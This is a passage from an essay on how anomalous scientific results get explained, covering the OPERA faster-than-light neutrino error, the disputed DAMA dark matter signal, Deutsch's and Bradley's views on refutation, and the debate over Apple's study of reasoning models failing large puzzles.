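To explain the sudden start, Feldman and Anderson used a theory in which clocks run at rates that depend on their distance from the centre of the galaxy. The theory allows two ways of relating these clocks to the ones engineers use. One gives a drift in the observed direction and the other in the opposite direction. They chose the one that agreed with the data, and admitted that they had no satisfactory reason for the choice. Because the theory could have fitted a drift in either direction, matching the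 observed one gives it little support.

Their paper did not change the general view. *Anomalous accelerations in spacecraft flybys of the Earth* (2017) describes the heat explanation as generally accepted, and *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* treats the 2012 work as conclusive. A few physicists still disagree, and *Impact models of gravitational and electrostatic forces* (2018) and *Post-Einsteinian Effects in the General Theory of Relativity from Higher-Order Riemannian Geometry* (2024) apply new theories to the anomaly.

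Turyshev's team left some questions open in 2012. They had studied Pioneer 11 in less detail, and had not explained why the spacecraft's spin changed, although they thought uneven heat might explain that too. To reduce the largest uncertainty, they suggested heating a copy of a generator in a vacuum chamber and measuring how its paint radiates.

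## The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, the physicists who ran OPERA, a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy, announced that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had reached them about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Relativity implies that this is impossible. The physicists could inspect their equipment, unlike the Pioneer spacecraft, and by February 2012 they had found two faults in the timing equipment. The main one was a fibre-optic cable that someone had not screwed in properly.

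### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

Neutrinos hardly interact with matter, so a beam of them can cross the 730 kilometres of rock between CERN and Gran Sasso. CERN made them by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds. Any proton in a pulse could have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected, so the team could not time individual journeys. Instead they recorded the shape of each pulse, added the shapes together, and found the travel time that best aligned the resulting curve with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos.

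Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos took 60.7 nanoseconds less, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and another 7.4 for possible errors in the equipment and the distance. The combined uncertainty is about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations from the speed of light. Chance would produce a discrepancy that large about once in a billion experiments, but those odds account only for errors the team knew about and had estimated correctly.

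An error in the distance was unlikely. Light travels 18 metres in 60 nanoseconds, and surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. They even detected a 7-centimetre shift caused by an earthquake in 2009.

Measuring the time involved many more steps. Each laboratory had an atomic clock and a GPS receiver, and the Swiss and German metrology institutes had checked that the two ends agreed to within a few nanoseconds. At Gran Sasso, a laser pulse carried the time from the surface to OPERA's master clock every millisecond, through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. The master clock then passed it to the detector's electronics. Each step added a delay, which the team had to measure and allow for. They had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007 as 40,996 nanoseconds, and believed that figure was accurate to within one nanosecond.

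The team had also used outdated calibrations until the end of the analysis, to avoid steering it towards a result they wanted. With these calibrations, the neutrinos seemed to be 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, and the team then applied corrections totalling 987.8 nanoseconds. This method protects against wishful thinking, but not against a wrong correction. The team wrote that no error they knew of could explain the result, declined to interpret it, and kept looking for others.

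### Could neutrinos outrun light?

The proposed explanations fell into four groups. Neutrinos might really travel faster than light, the team might have matched arrival times to pulses incorrectly, the clocks at the two laboratories might have been out of sync, or some hardware might have been faulty.

There was already evidence against the idea that neutrinos outrun light. In 1987 detectors had picked up neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by as much as OPERA's seemed to, about 25 parts in a million, they would have arrived four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. However, the supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so theorists could suppose that only high-energy neutrinos go faster than light.

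Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, made it harder to believe that the neutrinos had travelled faster than light. They calculated that a neutrino moving that fast would repeatedly lose energy by creating an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (2011) gives the average loss as 78% of the neutrino's energy each time. After 730 kilometres, few such neutrinos would have more than 12.5 GeV left (a GeV is a unit of particle energy). Yet about half of the 5,489 neutrinos whose energy OPERA could measure had more than 20 GeV.

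The argument assumes that energy and momentum are conserved in the usual way, and that a neutrino's speed does not vary sharply with its energy. *On the generality of the Cohen and Glashow constraints* (2011) found that only very peculiar theories could avoid the argument's conclusion. Some physicists proposed such theories. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) proposes that neutrinos behave much as light does, and only seem faster because matter affects light but not neutrinos. *A Resolution to Cherenkov-like Radiation of OPERA Neutrinos* (2011) questions the assumption that light's speed does not depend on its surroundings.

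*Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) points out that a theoretical argument cannot disprove an experiment, although it can rule out models that satisfy its assumptions. Nearly all the models proposed by then came close enough to satisfying them to be ruled out. The paper suggests that the few exceptions probably remained only because their inventors had not yet supplied enough detail for anyone to refute them.

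### Shorter pulses and seven neutrinos

Other physicists doubted the statistics, which *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011) discusses. The team could test directly for a statistical error. For two weeks in October and November 2011, CERN sent protons in bunches only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could tell which bunch each neutrino came from. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual and yielded only 20 usable neutrinos, but that was enough to measure the average arrival time to within 3.7 nanoseconds.

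The neutrinos again seemed to be about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake in fitting the curve and effects of the long pulses, such as the target heating up. The physicist Matt Strassler, who reconstructs the investigation in *OPERA* (2012), adds that the agreement between the two runs made an intermittent equipment fault unlikely. But the team had used the same clocks, fibre and distance in both runs, so a constant error in any of them would have affected both equally.

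ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory, recorded seven neutrinos from the same short bunches. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that their travel time differed from light's by 0.3 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. Even with only seven neutrinos, a discrepancy of 60 nanoseconds would have been almost six times the combined uncertainty.

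ICARUS used the same beam and, as Strassler notes, relied on OPERA's work to measure the distance between the two laboratories and link their clocks. An error in any of these should have made the neutrinos look early at ICARUS too. The fault therefore had to be in equipment that only OPERA used, unless a separate error at ICARUS happened to cancel a shared one.

### A loose fibre and a fast clock

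By the time ICARUS reported its result in March 2012, OPERA's physicists had found the faults. Strassler says they spent the first months checking the data analysis and the relativity calculations. Outsiders had sent them many questions of that sort, but no outsider could have known that a connector was loose. They did not check the timing equipment until December, when they measured the fibre's delay for the first time since 2007. It was 41,068.6 nanoseconds, about 73 more than before. The fibre was not fully screwed in, and once they tightened it, the delay fell back to 40,994.1 nanoseconds.

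The fibre ended in a box that converted the laser light into a voltage. The master clock registered each pulse when the voltage reached 5 volts. Because the fibre was badly attached, less light entered the box, the voltage rose more slowly, and the clock registered the pulse about 73 nanoseconds late. The clock therefore ran behind the true time, so OPERA recorded every neutrino as arriving too early.

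The master clock also ran fast, gaining 124 nanoseconds per second between corrections, which came every 0.6 seconds. This made neutrinos seem to arrive late, by up to 74 nanoseconds at the end of each cycle. The error averaged 37 nanoseconds over a full cycle, but most of CERN's neutrinos arrived towards the beginning, when the clock had gained less, so the drift hid only part of the fibre's effect.

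In the final version of their paper, from July 2012, Adam and colleagues corrected for both faults. The neutrinos in the main run were now 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8. Those in the short-bunch run were 1.9 nanoseconds late, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.7. Both results are consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

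The drift could have exposed the problem sooner, because it affected the two runs differently. In the short-bunch run, the neutrinos arrived very early in the cycle, when the clock had hardly drifted. In the main run they arrived a little later, but still early enough that the difference between the runs was small, and chance made it smaller. Strassler calculates that if the neutrinos in the main run had been spread evenly over the cycle, they would have seemed only about half as early as those in the short-bunch run. The team would then have known by November that something was wrong.

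### Muons through the mountain

Tightening the fibre proved that a loose connection could cause an error of the right size, but not that the connection had been loose while OPERA was collecting its data. A photograph taken for another purpose showed the fibre badly attached in October 2011, but the team could not find an earlier one.

They found the evidence they needed in data from LVD, a detector about 160 metres from OPERA that watches for neutrinos from collapsing stars. Physicists from the two experiments had been looking for large showers of cosmic rays that struck both detectors. Instead they found single muons, particles resembling heavy electrons, that passed through OPERA and reached LVD about 600 nanoseconds later. These muons were travelling horizontally, from a direction in which the mountain is unusually thin. Zichichi (2012), in *Time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, recalls that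 LVD's physicists had discovered this thin part in 1997, when they saw extra muons while looking towards the centre of the galaxy. They investigated before announcing anything, and traced the extra muons to the mountain's shape.

A muon takes the same time to cross the laboratory in any year, so if the recorded time changes, one of the clocks must have changed. This test involves no neutrinos and does not depend on the distance to CERN. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012), Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues compared the times of 306 muons that the detectors had recorded over 1,207 days. A single timing could be wrong by about 50 nanoseconds, so they took averages.

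| Period | Muons | Average time from OPERA to LVD (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September 2008–December 2011 | 242 | 668 ± 4 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

The average for the muons before September 2008 and after December 2011 was 595 ± 8 nanoseconds, compared with 668 ± 4 for the period in between. So OPERA's recorded times were 73 ± 9 nanoseconds too early during that period. LVD's three clocks had stayed in step, which suggested that the change was in OPERA. The muon data also showed the drift, at 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, in agreement with the 124 that the team had measured directly.

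The match between 73 nanoseconds from the muons and 73 from the fibre is partly luck. The muons from May to August 2008 gave an average about halfway between the earlier and later values, perhaps because the fault began during those months. Without them, the shift is about 91 nanoseconds, two standard errors from the fibre's 73. The muons are therefore better evidence for the direction and dates of the fault than for its exact size.

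In May 2012 CERN sent short bunches again. ICARUS recorded 25 neutrinos, and *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that their travel time differed from light's by 0.10 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 0.67 and 2.39. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2013) gives OPERA's new result as 0.6 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 0.4 and 3.0. A third detector in the laboratory also found no difference from the speed of light, according to *Measurement of CNGS muon neutrino speed with Borexino* (2012).

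### What "a timing error" would have left open

The checks excluded different kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Short bunches | Energy-loss argument | ICARUS | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos outrun light | Still possible | Rules out most versions | Rules it out | Would not cause the shift |
| Mistake in the statistics | Rule it out | No bearing | No bearing | Would not cause the shift |
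| Clocks at the two laboratories out of step | Still possible | No bearing | Makes it very unlikely | Would not cause the shift |
| Faulty hardware in OPERA | Still possible if constant | No bearing | Still possible | Support it |

Saying only that there was a timing error would have been true, but it would have ruled out little more than new physics and bad statistics. In their final paper, Adam and colleagues list 12 sources of uncertainty in the main measurement, including nine that concern timing, and the error could have come from any of those nine. Three were at CERN, and a fourth was the link between the two laboratories. The muons had nothing to do with CERN, so none of these four could explain the shift that Agafonova's team found, which left five sources, all in OPERA.

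The dates reduced the five remaining suspects to one. A slow sensor or a miscalculated delay in a chip would not explain an error that appeared in the summer of 2008 and disappeared when someone tightened a fibre in December 2011. Going from nine suspects to one is 3.2 bits on the measure of elimination used for the lettuce cabinet. The dates also covered all the neutrino data. A fault that began in 2010 could not have explained why the neutrinos of 2009 were early too.

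The direction of the shift mattered because the team had found two faults. The clock drift, at up to 74 nanoseconds, seemed large enough to be important, but it made neutrinos look late. Someone who knew only that the clock was inaccurate might have blamed the drift, but correcting for that alone would have made the neutrinos seem even faster.

The drift was a rival explanation missing from the 12 listed sources of uncertainty, and the team found it by chance. The fibre was on the list, but with an uncertainty of one nanosecond in the original paper. The team had considered the correct explanation and dismissed it because of four-year-old measurements. Strassler finds it mystifying that they did not check the timing again before announcing such a result.

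The explanation could easily have failed, because the muons might have shown no shift, a shift in the other direction, or one that began only in 2011. They were therefore a severe test of the explanation, and the result did not depend on how fast neutrinos travel.

### When does a failed prediction refute a theory?

The physicist David Deutsch uses OPERA as an example in his account of scientific testing, which builds on Popper's. Deutsch holds that a failed prediction makes a theory "problematic" but does not refute it. Investigators may solve the problem by changing the theory or their assumptions about the experiment. They tentatively refute the theory only when it is no longer a good explanation and they have a rival that is a good explanation of the same things. A crucial test therefore needs at least two good explanations to choose between. Ideally, every possible result would make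 all but one of them problematic.

Deutsch's three marks of a bad explanation are failing to account for the facts, conflicting with good explanations, and being easy to adapt to account for anything. In the autumn of 2011, every explanation of OPERA's result had at least one of these marks. Relativity and sound equipment together did not explain why the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds early. Faster-than-light neutrinos would have explained it, but conflicted with much of the rest of physics. An unspecified timing error was easy to adapt, because it could have accounted for neutrinos that were early, late or on time. The badly attached fibre had none of the marks once the team had worked out how it delayed the clock and when the fault began.

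Deutsch remarks that nobody produced a good explanation using new laws of physics, and that the only good explanation was the badly attached cable. He leaves out the drift, but this matters little, because correcting for the cable alone would have brought the neutrinos' arrival time to within about 12 nanoseconds of light's, close to the margin of error. On his account, relativity was briefly problematic but never close to refutation, because it had no good rival.

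Deutsch accepts Duhem's point that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. But he thinks this seldom slows science down, because good explanations are scarce. Investigators may logically be able to reject any of countless assumptions, but they usually have only one good explanation or none, and rarely two.

He also explains error estimates in a way that fits OPERA. If physicists estimate that unknown faults could shift a result by 7 nanoseconds, they mean that a much larger error would show they had misunderstood their apparatus. Repeating the measurement doesn't reduce such an error, so with a loose fibre, OPERA could have timed a million neutrinos and still found them all early.

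### The Bayesian objection

Deutsch rejects the Bayesian view that scientists should use evidence to decide how probable a theory is. But most physicists thought OPERA's result was probably wrong long before anyone had an explanation. Strassler does not recall talking to any serious scientist who thought it was likely to be right.

A Bayesian can justify this. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that such a complicated experiment has an unnoticed fault that would make neutrinos look about 60 nanoseconds early, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that neutrinos really are that fast. After the announcement, a fault is still a thousand times more likely than faster neutrinos. The six standard deviations don't change this comparison, because they rule out only chance. These numbers are invented, but the physicist would have to trust the equipment far more, or relativity far less, to reach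 the opposite conclusion.

The philosopher Darren Bradley makes a more general objection in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory* (2017). He argues that Bayesians can do everything Popper's followers can. They reject a theory if something happens that the theory rules out, and they can adopt Deutsch's demand for good explanations. He adds that they can also say how strongly less decisive evidence supports a theory, which Deutsch cannot.

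Bradley also finds Deutsch's definitions circular. Deutsch defines what we should expect in terms of problems, and problems in terms of explanation. But he describes a bad explanation as one that does not "account for" the facts, which seems to mean that it does not explain them. Bradley's example is a theory on which every possible result happens somewhere. Deutsch says such a theory fails to explain why we see one particular result, and Bradley asks why it fails to. The circularity matters less in OPERA's case, because the team could spell out how a loose fibre leads to an early arrival time.

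Deutsch had already given part of his reply in the paper that Bradley criticises. Losing confidence in a theory means becoming more confident that it is false, but "relativity is false" explains nothing and does not imply that neutrinos should arrive 60 nanoseconds early rather than 60 late. Deutsch compares scientists to jurors, who he thinks should ask whether there is a good explanation that clears the defendant, rather than estimate the probability of guilt.

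This is a fair description of how the OPERA case ended. A physicist who was 99.9% sure that the equipment was faulty still had to find the fibre, and being that sure would not have helped them find it. The description is less convincing for the months before. Deutsch can say that faster-than-light neutrinos were a bad explanation because they conflicted with good ones, but he cannot say how strongly this counted against them.

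The difficulty would have been greater if the team had never found the loose fibre. ICARUS would still have timed its seven neutrinos, and almost everyone would have concluded that OPERA's equipment was at fault. By Deutsch's standards, "something is wrong with OPERA" would have remained a bad explanation even though it was true, because it could be adapted to fit any result.

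## A dark matter signal that others could not find

Nobody has found the cause of another unusual result from Gran Sasso, the underground laboratory where OPERA's physicists found their loose fibre. For more than twenty-five years, detectors run there by the DAMA collaboration counted slightly more faint flashes of light in June than in December, which the team attributes to dark matter. Two other teams have since looked for the same yearly variation with detectors made of the same material, and neither found it.

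### Why dark matter should have a season

Astronomers infer from dark matter's gravity that it makes up about 27% of the energy content of the universe, but nobody knows what it consists of. One candidate is the WIMP, or weakly interacting massive particle. If a cloud of WIMPs fills our galaxy, the sun carries the earth through it, and a WIMP should occasionally strike an atomic nucleus. In a sodium iodide crystal, the struck nucleus produces a faint flash that light sensors can record.

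The earth also moves around the sun, at about 30 kilometres per second. Around the start of June, part of this motion adds to the sun's own, and around the start of December it subtracts. The detector should therefore meet more WIMPs in June, and its count should depart from the average by

A cos(2π(t − t₀)/T),

where T is one year and t₀ is about 2 June. The amplitude A depends on properties of the WIMP that nobody knows. This explanation is precise about timing, but not about size.

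The DAMA team first reported a hint of such a rhythm in 1997, using nine crystals. In 2003 it replaced them with DAMA/LIBRA, which had 25 crystals weighing 9.7 kilograms each and ran until 2024. In *Model-independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2-empowered*, Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2026) combine all the data. For flashes with energies between 2 and 6 keV (thousand electronvolts), they find an amplitude of 10.3 ± 0.7 counts per day, per tonne of crystal and per keV. This is 15.3 standard deviations from zero, so chance can't explain it. The peak falls on day 153.5 of the year, give or take 3.8 days, which is consistent with 2 June (day 152.5). The total count is about 800 in the same units, so the rate rises and falls by little more than 1%.

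Two further features fit dark matter. The rhythm appears only in events where a single crystal flashed, and a WIMP would almost never hit two crystals in succession. *Dark Matter* (2022), a summary of the DAMA results, reports that the same equipment and software were used for single-crystal and multiple-crystal events, so a fault in the equipment or software should have affected both kinds. The rhythm is also absent above 6 keV.

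The period fits less well. A dark matter signal should repeat every year, but when Bernabei and colleagues let the period vary, the best value was 0.9975 ± 0.0005 years. That is almost a day short, which would shift the peak by more than three weeks over the life of the project. They consider the result compatible with dark matter, and a fit with the period fixed at one year is also acceptable. But by their figures, letting both the period and the peak date vary improves the fit by an amount that would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 times.

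### Why other materials did not settle it

Physicists have also looked for WIMPs with xenon, argon and germanium detectors. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, report that the xenon detectors are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's and have found no dark matter. All three authors work on experiments designed to test DAMA.

To compare results from xenon and sodium iodide detectors, a physicist has to assume how strongly WIMPs interact with each kind of nucleus, as well as their density and speed in the galaxy. A defender of the signal can reject these auxiliary assumptions. For example, a particle that struck sodium or iodine but rarely xenon would show up in DAMA's sodium iodide crystals while xenon detectors saw little or nothing.

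Physicists could test part of this idea without sodium. The KIMS experiment in South Korea used about 100 kilograms of caesium iodide, and in 2007 it ruled out collisions between iodine and WIMPs heavier than about 20 protons as the cause of DAMA's signal. In 2018 DAMA reported results down to 1 keV, where it had previously stopped at 2, and these ruled out the simplest kind of WIMP. According to Martinez and colleagues, an analysis by Baum and others showed that the signal should have grown sharply below 2 keV if the WIMPs were about ten times as heavy as a proton, and shrunk if they were about a hundred times as heavy. The signal DAMA observed grew gently. The DAMA team replied that WIMPs could still fit the data, given other possible kinds of interaction and uncertainties about the galaxy and the detectors.

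The idea that WIMPs produce no detectable signal in xenon was testable, though it may look like an ad hoc change. If it was right, anyone with enough pure sodium iodide, anywhere on earth, should see the same yearly cycle, peaking in June.

### The same crystals in Spain and South Korea

Two groups built detectors to check this. COSINE-100 ran under a mountain at Yangyang, in South Korea, from October 2016 to March 2023, with 61 kilograms of usable crystal. *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (2024) reports that the team matched its energy scale to DAMA's. ANAIS-112 ran at Canfranc, in the Spanish Pyrenees, from August 2017 to January 2026, with 112.5 kilograms. Neither group could get crystals as pure as DAMA's, and both had a background several times higher.

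Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues (2025) report six years of ANAIS-112 results alongside those of DAMA/LIBRA and COSINE-100 in *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*. Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025) combine the results of the two newer experiments in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*. The amplitudes below are in counts per day per tonne per keV, with the period fixed at one year and the peak at 2 June.

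| Experiment | Exposure (kg × years) | Amplitude, 1–6 keV | Amplitude, 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA, data published by 2020 | 1,126 (1–6 keV); 2,462 (2–6 keV) | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| COSINE-100 | 358 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| ANAIS-112 | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 combined | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

The combined result is consistent with no rhythm. It excludes DAMA's amplitude at 4.7 standard deviations in the wider energy range and 3.5 in the narrower one. ANAIS-112 contributes more to this exclusion than COSINE-100, whose amplitude between 2 and 6 keV is only about 1.5 standard deviations below DAMA's. DAMA's 2026 amplitudes are slightly smaller and more precise than those in the table, but the comparison hardly changes.

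Amaré and colleagues also checked that they would have noticed a signal like DAMA's. They simulated their experiment 20,000 times with that signal added, and on average their analysis recovered its full amplitude. Simulated fluctuations of about 5% in the detector's efficiency could sometimes hide the signal, but the real fluctuations were only about 0.3%. The search was therefore a severe test of the claim that DAMA's rhythm should appear in any sodium iodide.

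*Hunting dark matter* (2026), a November review, still gives the six-year results as the latest from ANAIS-112. Martinez and colleagues estimate that the full data will be sensitive enough to exclude DAMA's signal at about five standard deviations.

### Crystals that might respond differently

The strongest remaining defence of the dark matter explanation is based on how the crystals turn collisions into light. A struck nucleus gives off much less light than an electron with the same energy. Physicists call the ratio the quenching factor, and they calibrate their detectors mainly with electrons. In 1996 the DAMA team measured a quenching factor of 0.30 for sodium, while ANAIS physicists found about 0.21 for crystals like theirs. If both are right, flashes DAMA records at 2 to 6 keV come from sodium nuclei with 6.7 to 20 keV of energy, and ANAIS-112 would record the same collisions at only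 1.3 to 4 keV.

Amaré and colleagues repeated their analysis in that range and found an amplitude of 0.0 ± 2.3, which excludes DAMA's at 4.2 standard deviations. They could not do the same for DAMA's data between 1 and 2 keV, because some of those collisions would fall below the lowest energy they analyze. This problem does not arise if dark matter strikes electrons, since both teams calibrate with electrons.

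Busoni, Cornell and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter*, looked for any dark matter signal that could appear in DAMA's detector but not in the other two. For a broad family of particles, the experiments disagree at 5.1 standard deviations, or 4.6 if DAMA's crystals have the quenching factors its team measured. Busoni and colleagues could reduce the disagreement to a reasonable level only by heavily tuning the particle's properties, for example so that it strikes sodium most often in one season and iodine most often in the opposite one. Their best-fitting particle would also have caused about 8,000 flashes in part of COSINE-100's early data. COSINE-100 expected 31,572 flashes there from radioactivity, give or take 1,074, and recorded 32,294, which is too few to include another 8,000.

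### The search for an ordinary cause

If the cause is not dark matter, it may be something at Gran Sasso that changes with the seasons. The laboratory's air contains varying levels of radon, a radioactive gas, and the number of cosmic-ray muons that get through the mountain changes over the year. The DAMA team estimated for its first detector that radon, temperature, electronic noise, muons and neutrons could each account for at most a hundredth of the signal. Outsiders have suggested a delayed glow left in the crystals by muons, and helium leaking into the light sensors. Martinez and colleagues think none of these is likely to produce a signal of the right size at the right time every year. The null results from Spain and South Korea do not rule out a local cause, because an effect peculiar to Gran Sasso would not show up there.

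The signal could also come from the way the DAMA team analyses its data. The team subtracts the average count from each cycle of about a year, then fits the cosine to what is left. Suppose that the background rises steadily by b counts a year. After the subtraction, each cycle climbs from −b/2 to b/2, and the next starts again at −b/2. A cosine fitted to this sawtooth has an amplitude of b/π, although nothing in the detector follows a yearly cycle. To produce DAMA's amplitude, b would have to be about 32 counts a year, or 4% of the total.

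The date of the false peak depends on whether the background rises or falls. If the cycles begin in early September, a rising background produces a peak in early June, as DAMA observed, and a falling one produces a peak in early December. Radioactive impurities decay, so the background should fall. *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method* (2022) confirms the effect with real data. The method produced a yearly variation about as large as DAMA's, but it peaked at nearly the opposite time of year. *The SABRE South Technical Design Report Executive Summary* (2024) adds that DAMA's crystals are too pure to produce an effect as large as DAMA's signal. James (2024), in *The DAMA/LIBRA signal*, varied the amounts of tritium and radioactive lead in a simulated DAMA detector and found several other mismatches with DAMA's results.

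The DAMA team also replies that this explanation would require a steadily rising background. Over ten years, the necessary rise would increase the count by 40%, and nobody has suggested a convincing source for it. But outsiders can't check whether the background rose because the team, unlike ANAIS and COSINE, has not published its data in a form that would let them repeat the analysis. For the same reason, they can't check how the team separates real flashes from noise in the light sensors, which dominates at these energies.

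Bernabei and colleagues maintain that no known fault or side effect could produce the signal's full amplitude and all its other features. They may be right about every cause anyone has proposed, but their argument, like the lettuce grower's case for a broken fan, fails if nobody has listed the actual cause.

In July 2026, Misiaszek (2026) added a possible explanation to the list in *Node-locked phase of annual modulations from the gravitational chiral anomaly*. The earth crosses the plane of the sun's equator every year on 6 or 7 June. The sun's rotation slightly distorts the space around it, and one measure of the distortion changes sign at that plane. If the crystals somehow responded to this change, the rhythm could peak on 7 or 8 June, and a curve with that peak fits a sample of DAMA's data almost as well as dark matter does. Misiaszek does not predict the size of the effect, and concedes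 that in standard theory it would be far too small to observe. It should also occur in Spain and South Korea on the same date. There is therefore little reason to believe this explanation, but people who had argued for dark matter because nothing in the solar system has the right date had overlooked the sun's equator.

### What the null results exclude

If all three detectors respond alike, the combined result between 1 and 6 keV is roughly 36,000 times as probable with no signal as with DAMA's signal. By Bayes' theorem, a physicist who was 99% sure that dark matter caused DAMA's rhythm should then be only about 0.3% sure, even without knowing what else could have caused it.

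Now suppose the physicist allows a 1% chance that some unnoticed difference between the crystals hides the signal in Spain and South Korea. The factor of 36,000 shrinks to about 100, and confidence falls only to about 50%. Collecting more data with the same detectors would not lower it much further. Measuring the quenching factor of DAMA's own crystals would do more. Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics has kept the crystals, and Martinez and colleagues urge physicists to test them. (Few physicists would start at 99%, given the results from xenon. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 0.1%, even with the same doubt about the crystals.)

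The null results therefore come close to excluding the hypothesis that dark matter causes DAMA's rhythm by striking sodium, iodine or electrons in the ordinary way. They do not test whether dark matter exists. The rhythm could still come from a seasonal effect at Gran Sasso, a peculiarity of DAMA's crystals or sensors, the way DAMA selects or analyzes events, a dark matter particle with heavily tuned properties, or something nobody has thought of.

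### Can a result be refuted before anyone explains it?

Deutsch holds that refuting a theory requires a good rival explanation. A defender of this view can say that dark matter has become a bad explanation of DAMA's rhythm, because the particle must now be adjusted so that every other detector misses it. But no rival explains the rhythm well either, so the defender would call the rhythm an unsolved problem rather than say the dark matter explanation has been refuted. Physicists still treat the rhythm as a problem, since they are building more detectors to investigate it.

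A critic will answer that ANAIS and COSINE did not need a rival hypothesis to count against DAMA. Their physicists knew in advance the amplitude and date of the signal they should find if DAMA was right. They showed that they would very probably detect such a signal, but they did not. Perrine's eclipse photographs counted against Vulcan in the same way, years before Einstein explained Mercury's motion.

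The defender can reply that there was a rival. The decay of known isotopes, without any dark matter, explains how the counts in ANAIS-112 changed over six years, so physicists did use the experiment to choose between two explanations. The defender is right about the new data, but concedes most of what the critic wanted. If a rival has to explain only the new data, and not the rhythm that DAMA recorded, physicists can reject dark matter as the cause of that rhythm without knowing what the cause is.

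The critic seems to be right about the exclusion, but the missing explanation still causes a problem for the next experiment. The SABRE collaboration plans one sodium iodide detector at Gran Sasso and another in a gold mine in Australia. A June peak at Gran Sasso might come from dark matter or from whatever affected DAMA, and nobody would know what to shield the detector from. The Australian detector should help to separate the two, because dark matter would also peak in June there, while an effect of the local summer would peak around December.

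## Language models that failed long puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that some of the best language models of the time could solve small versions of four puzzles but almost no large ones. Many people took this as evidence that the models could not reason, while others blamed the test. As with OPERA's neutrinos, the fault could lie in the thing under study or in the equipment, which here meant the puzzles, the instructions and the program that marked the answers.

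### Four puzzles that grow

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They chose puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces, without changing the rules.

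In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top ones.

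| Puzzle | Fewest moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, N of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, N pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, N blocks | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves and marked an answer wrong if it broke a rule or did not finish in the right position. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current models may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable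 reasoning".

"The models cannot reason" is a vague explanation of these failures. It fits a collapse at 4 disks as well as one at 14, and it doesn't imply where in a list of moves the first mistake should come. The critics' explanations were more precise, so people could test them.

### Was there room for the answer?

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published within days, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers. In someone else's earlier repetition of the test, a model had stopped, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing of the reply.)

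The first version of the reply assumed that a model had to write out its whole list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 6 or 7 disks, which is about where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models did not do this. The corrected version uses 10 tokens a move, so a single list for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens and fits easily within the limit. The limit had seemed to match the point of failure only because of the mistaken assumption.

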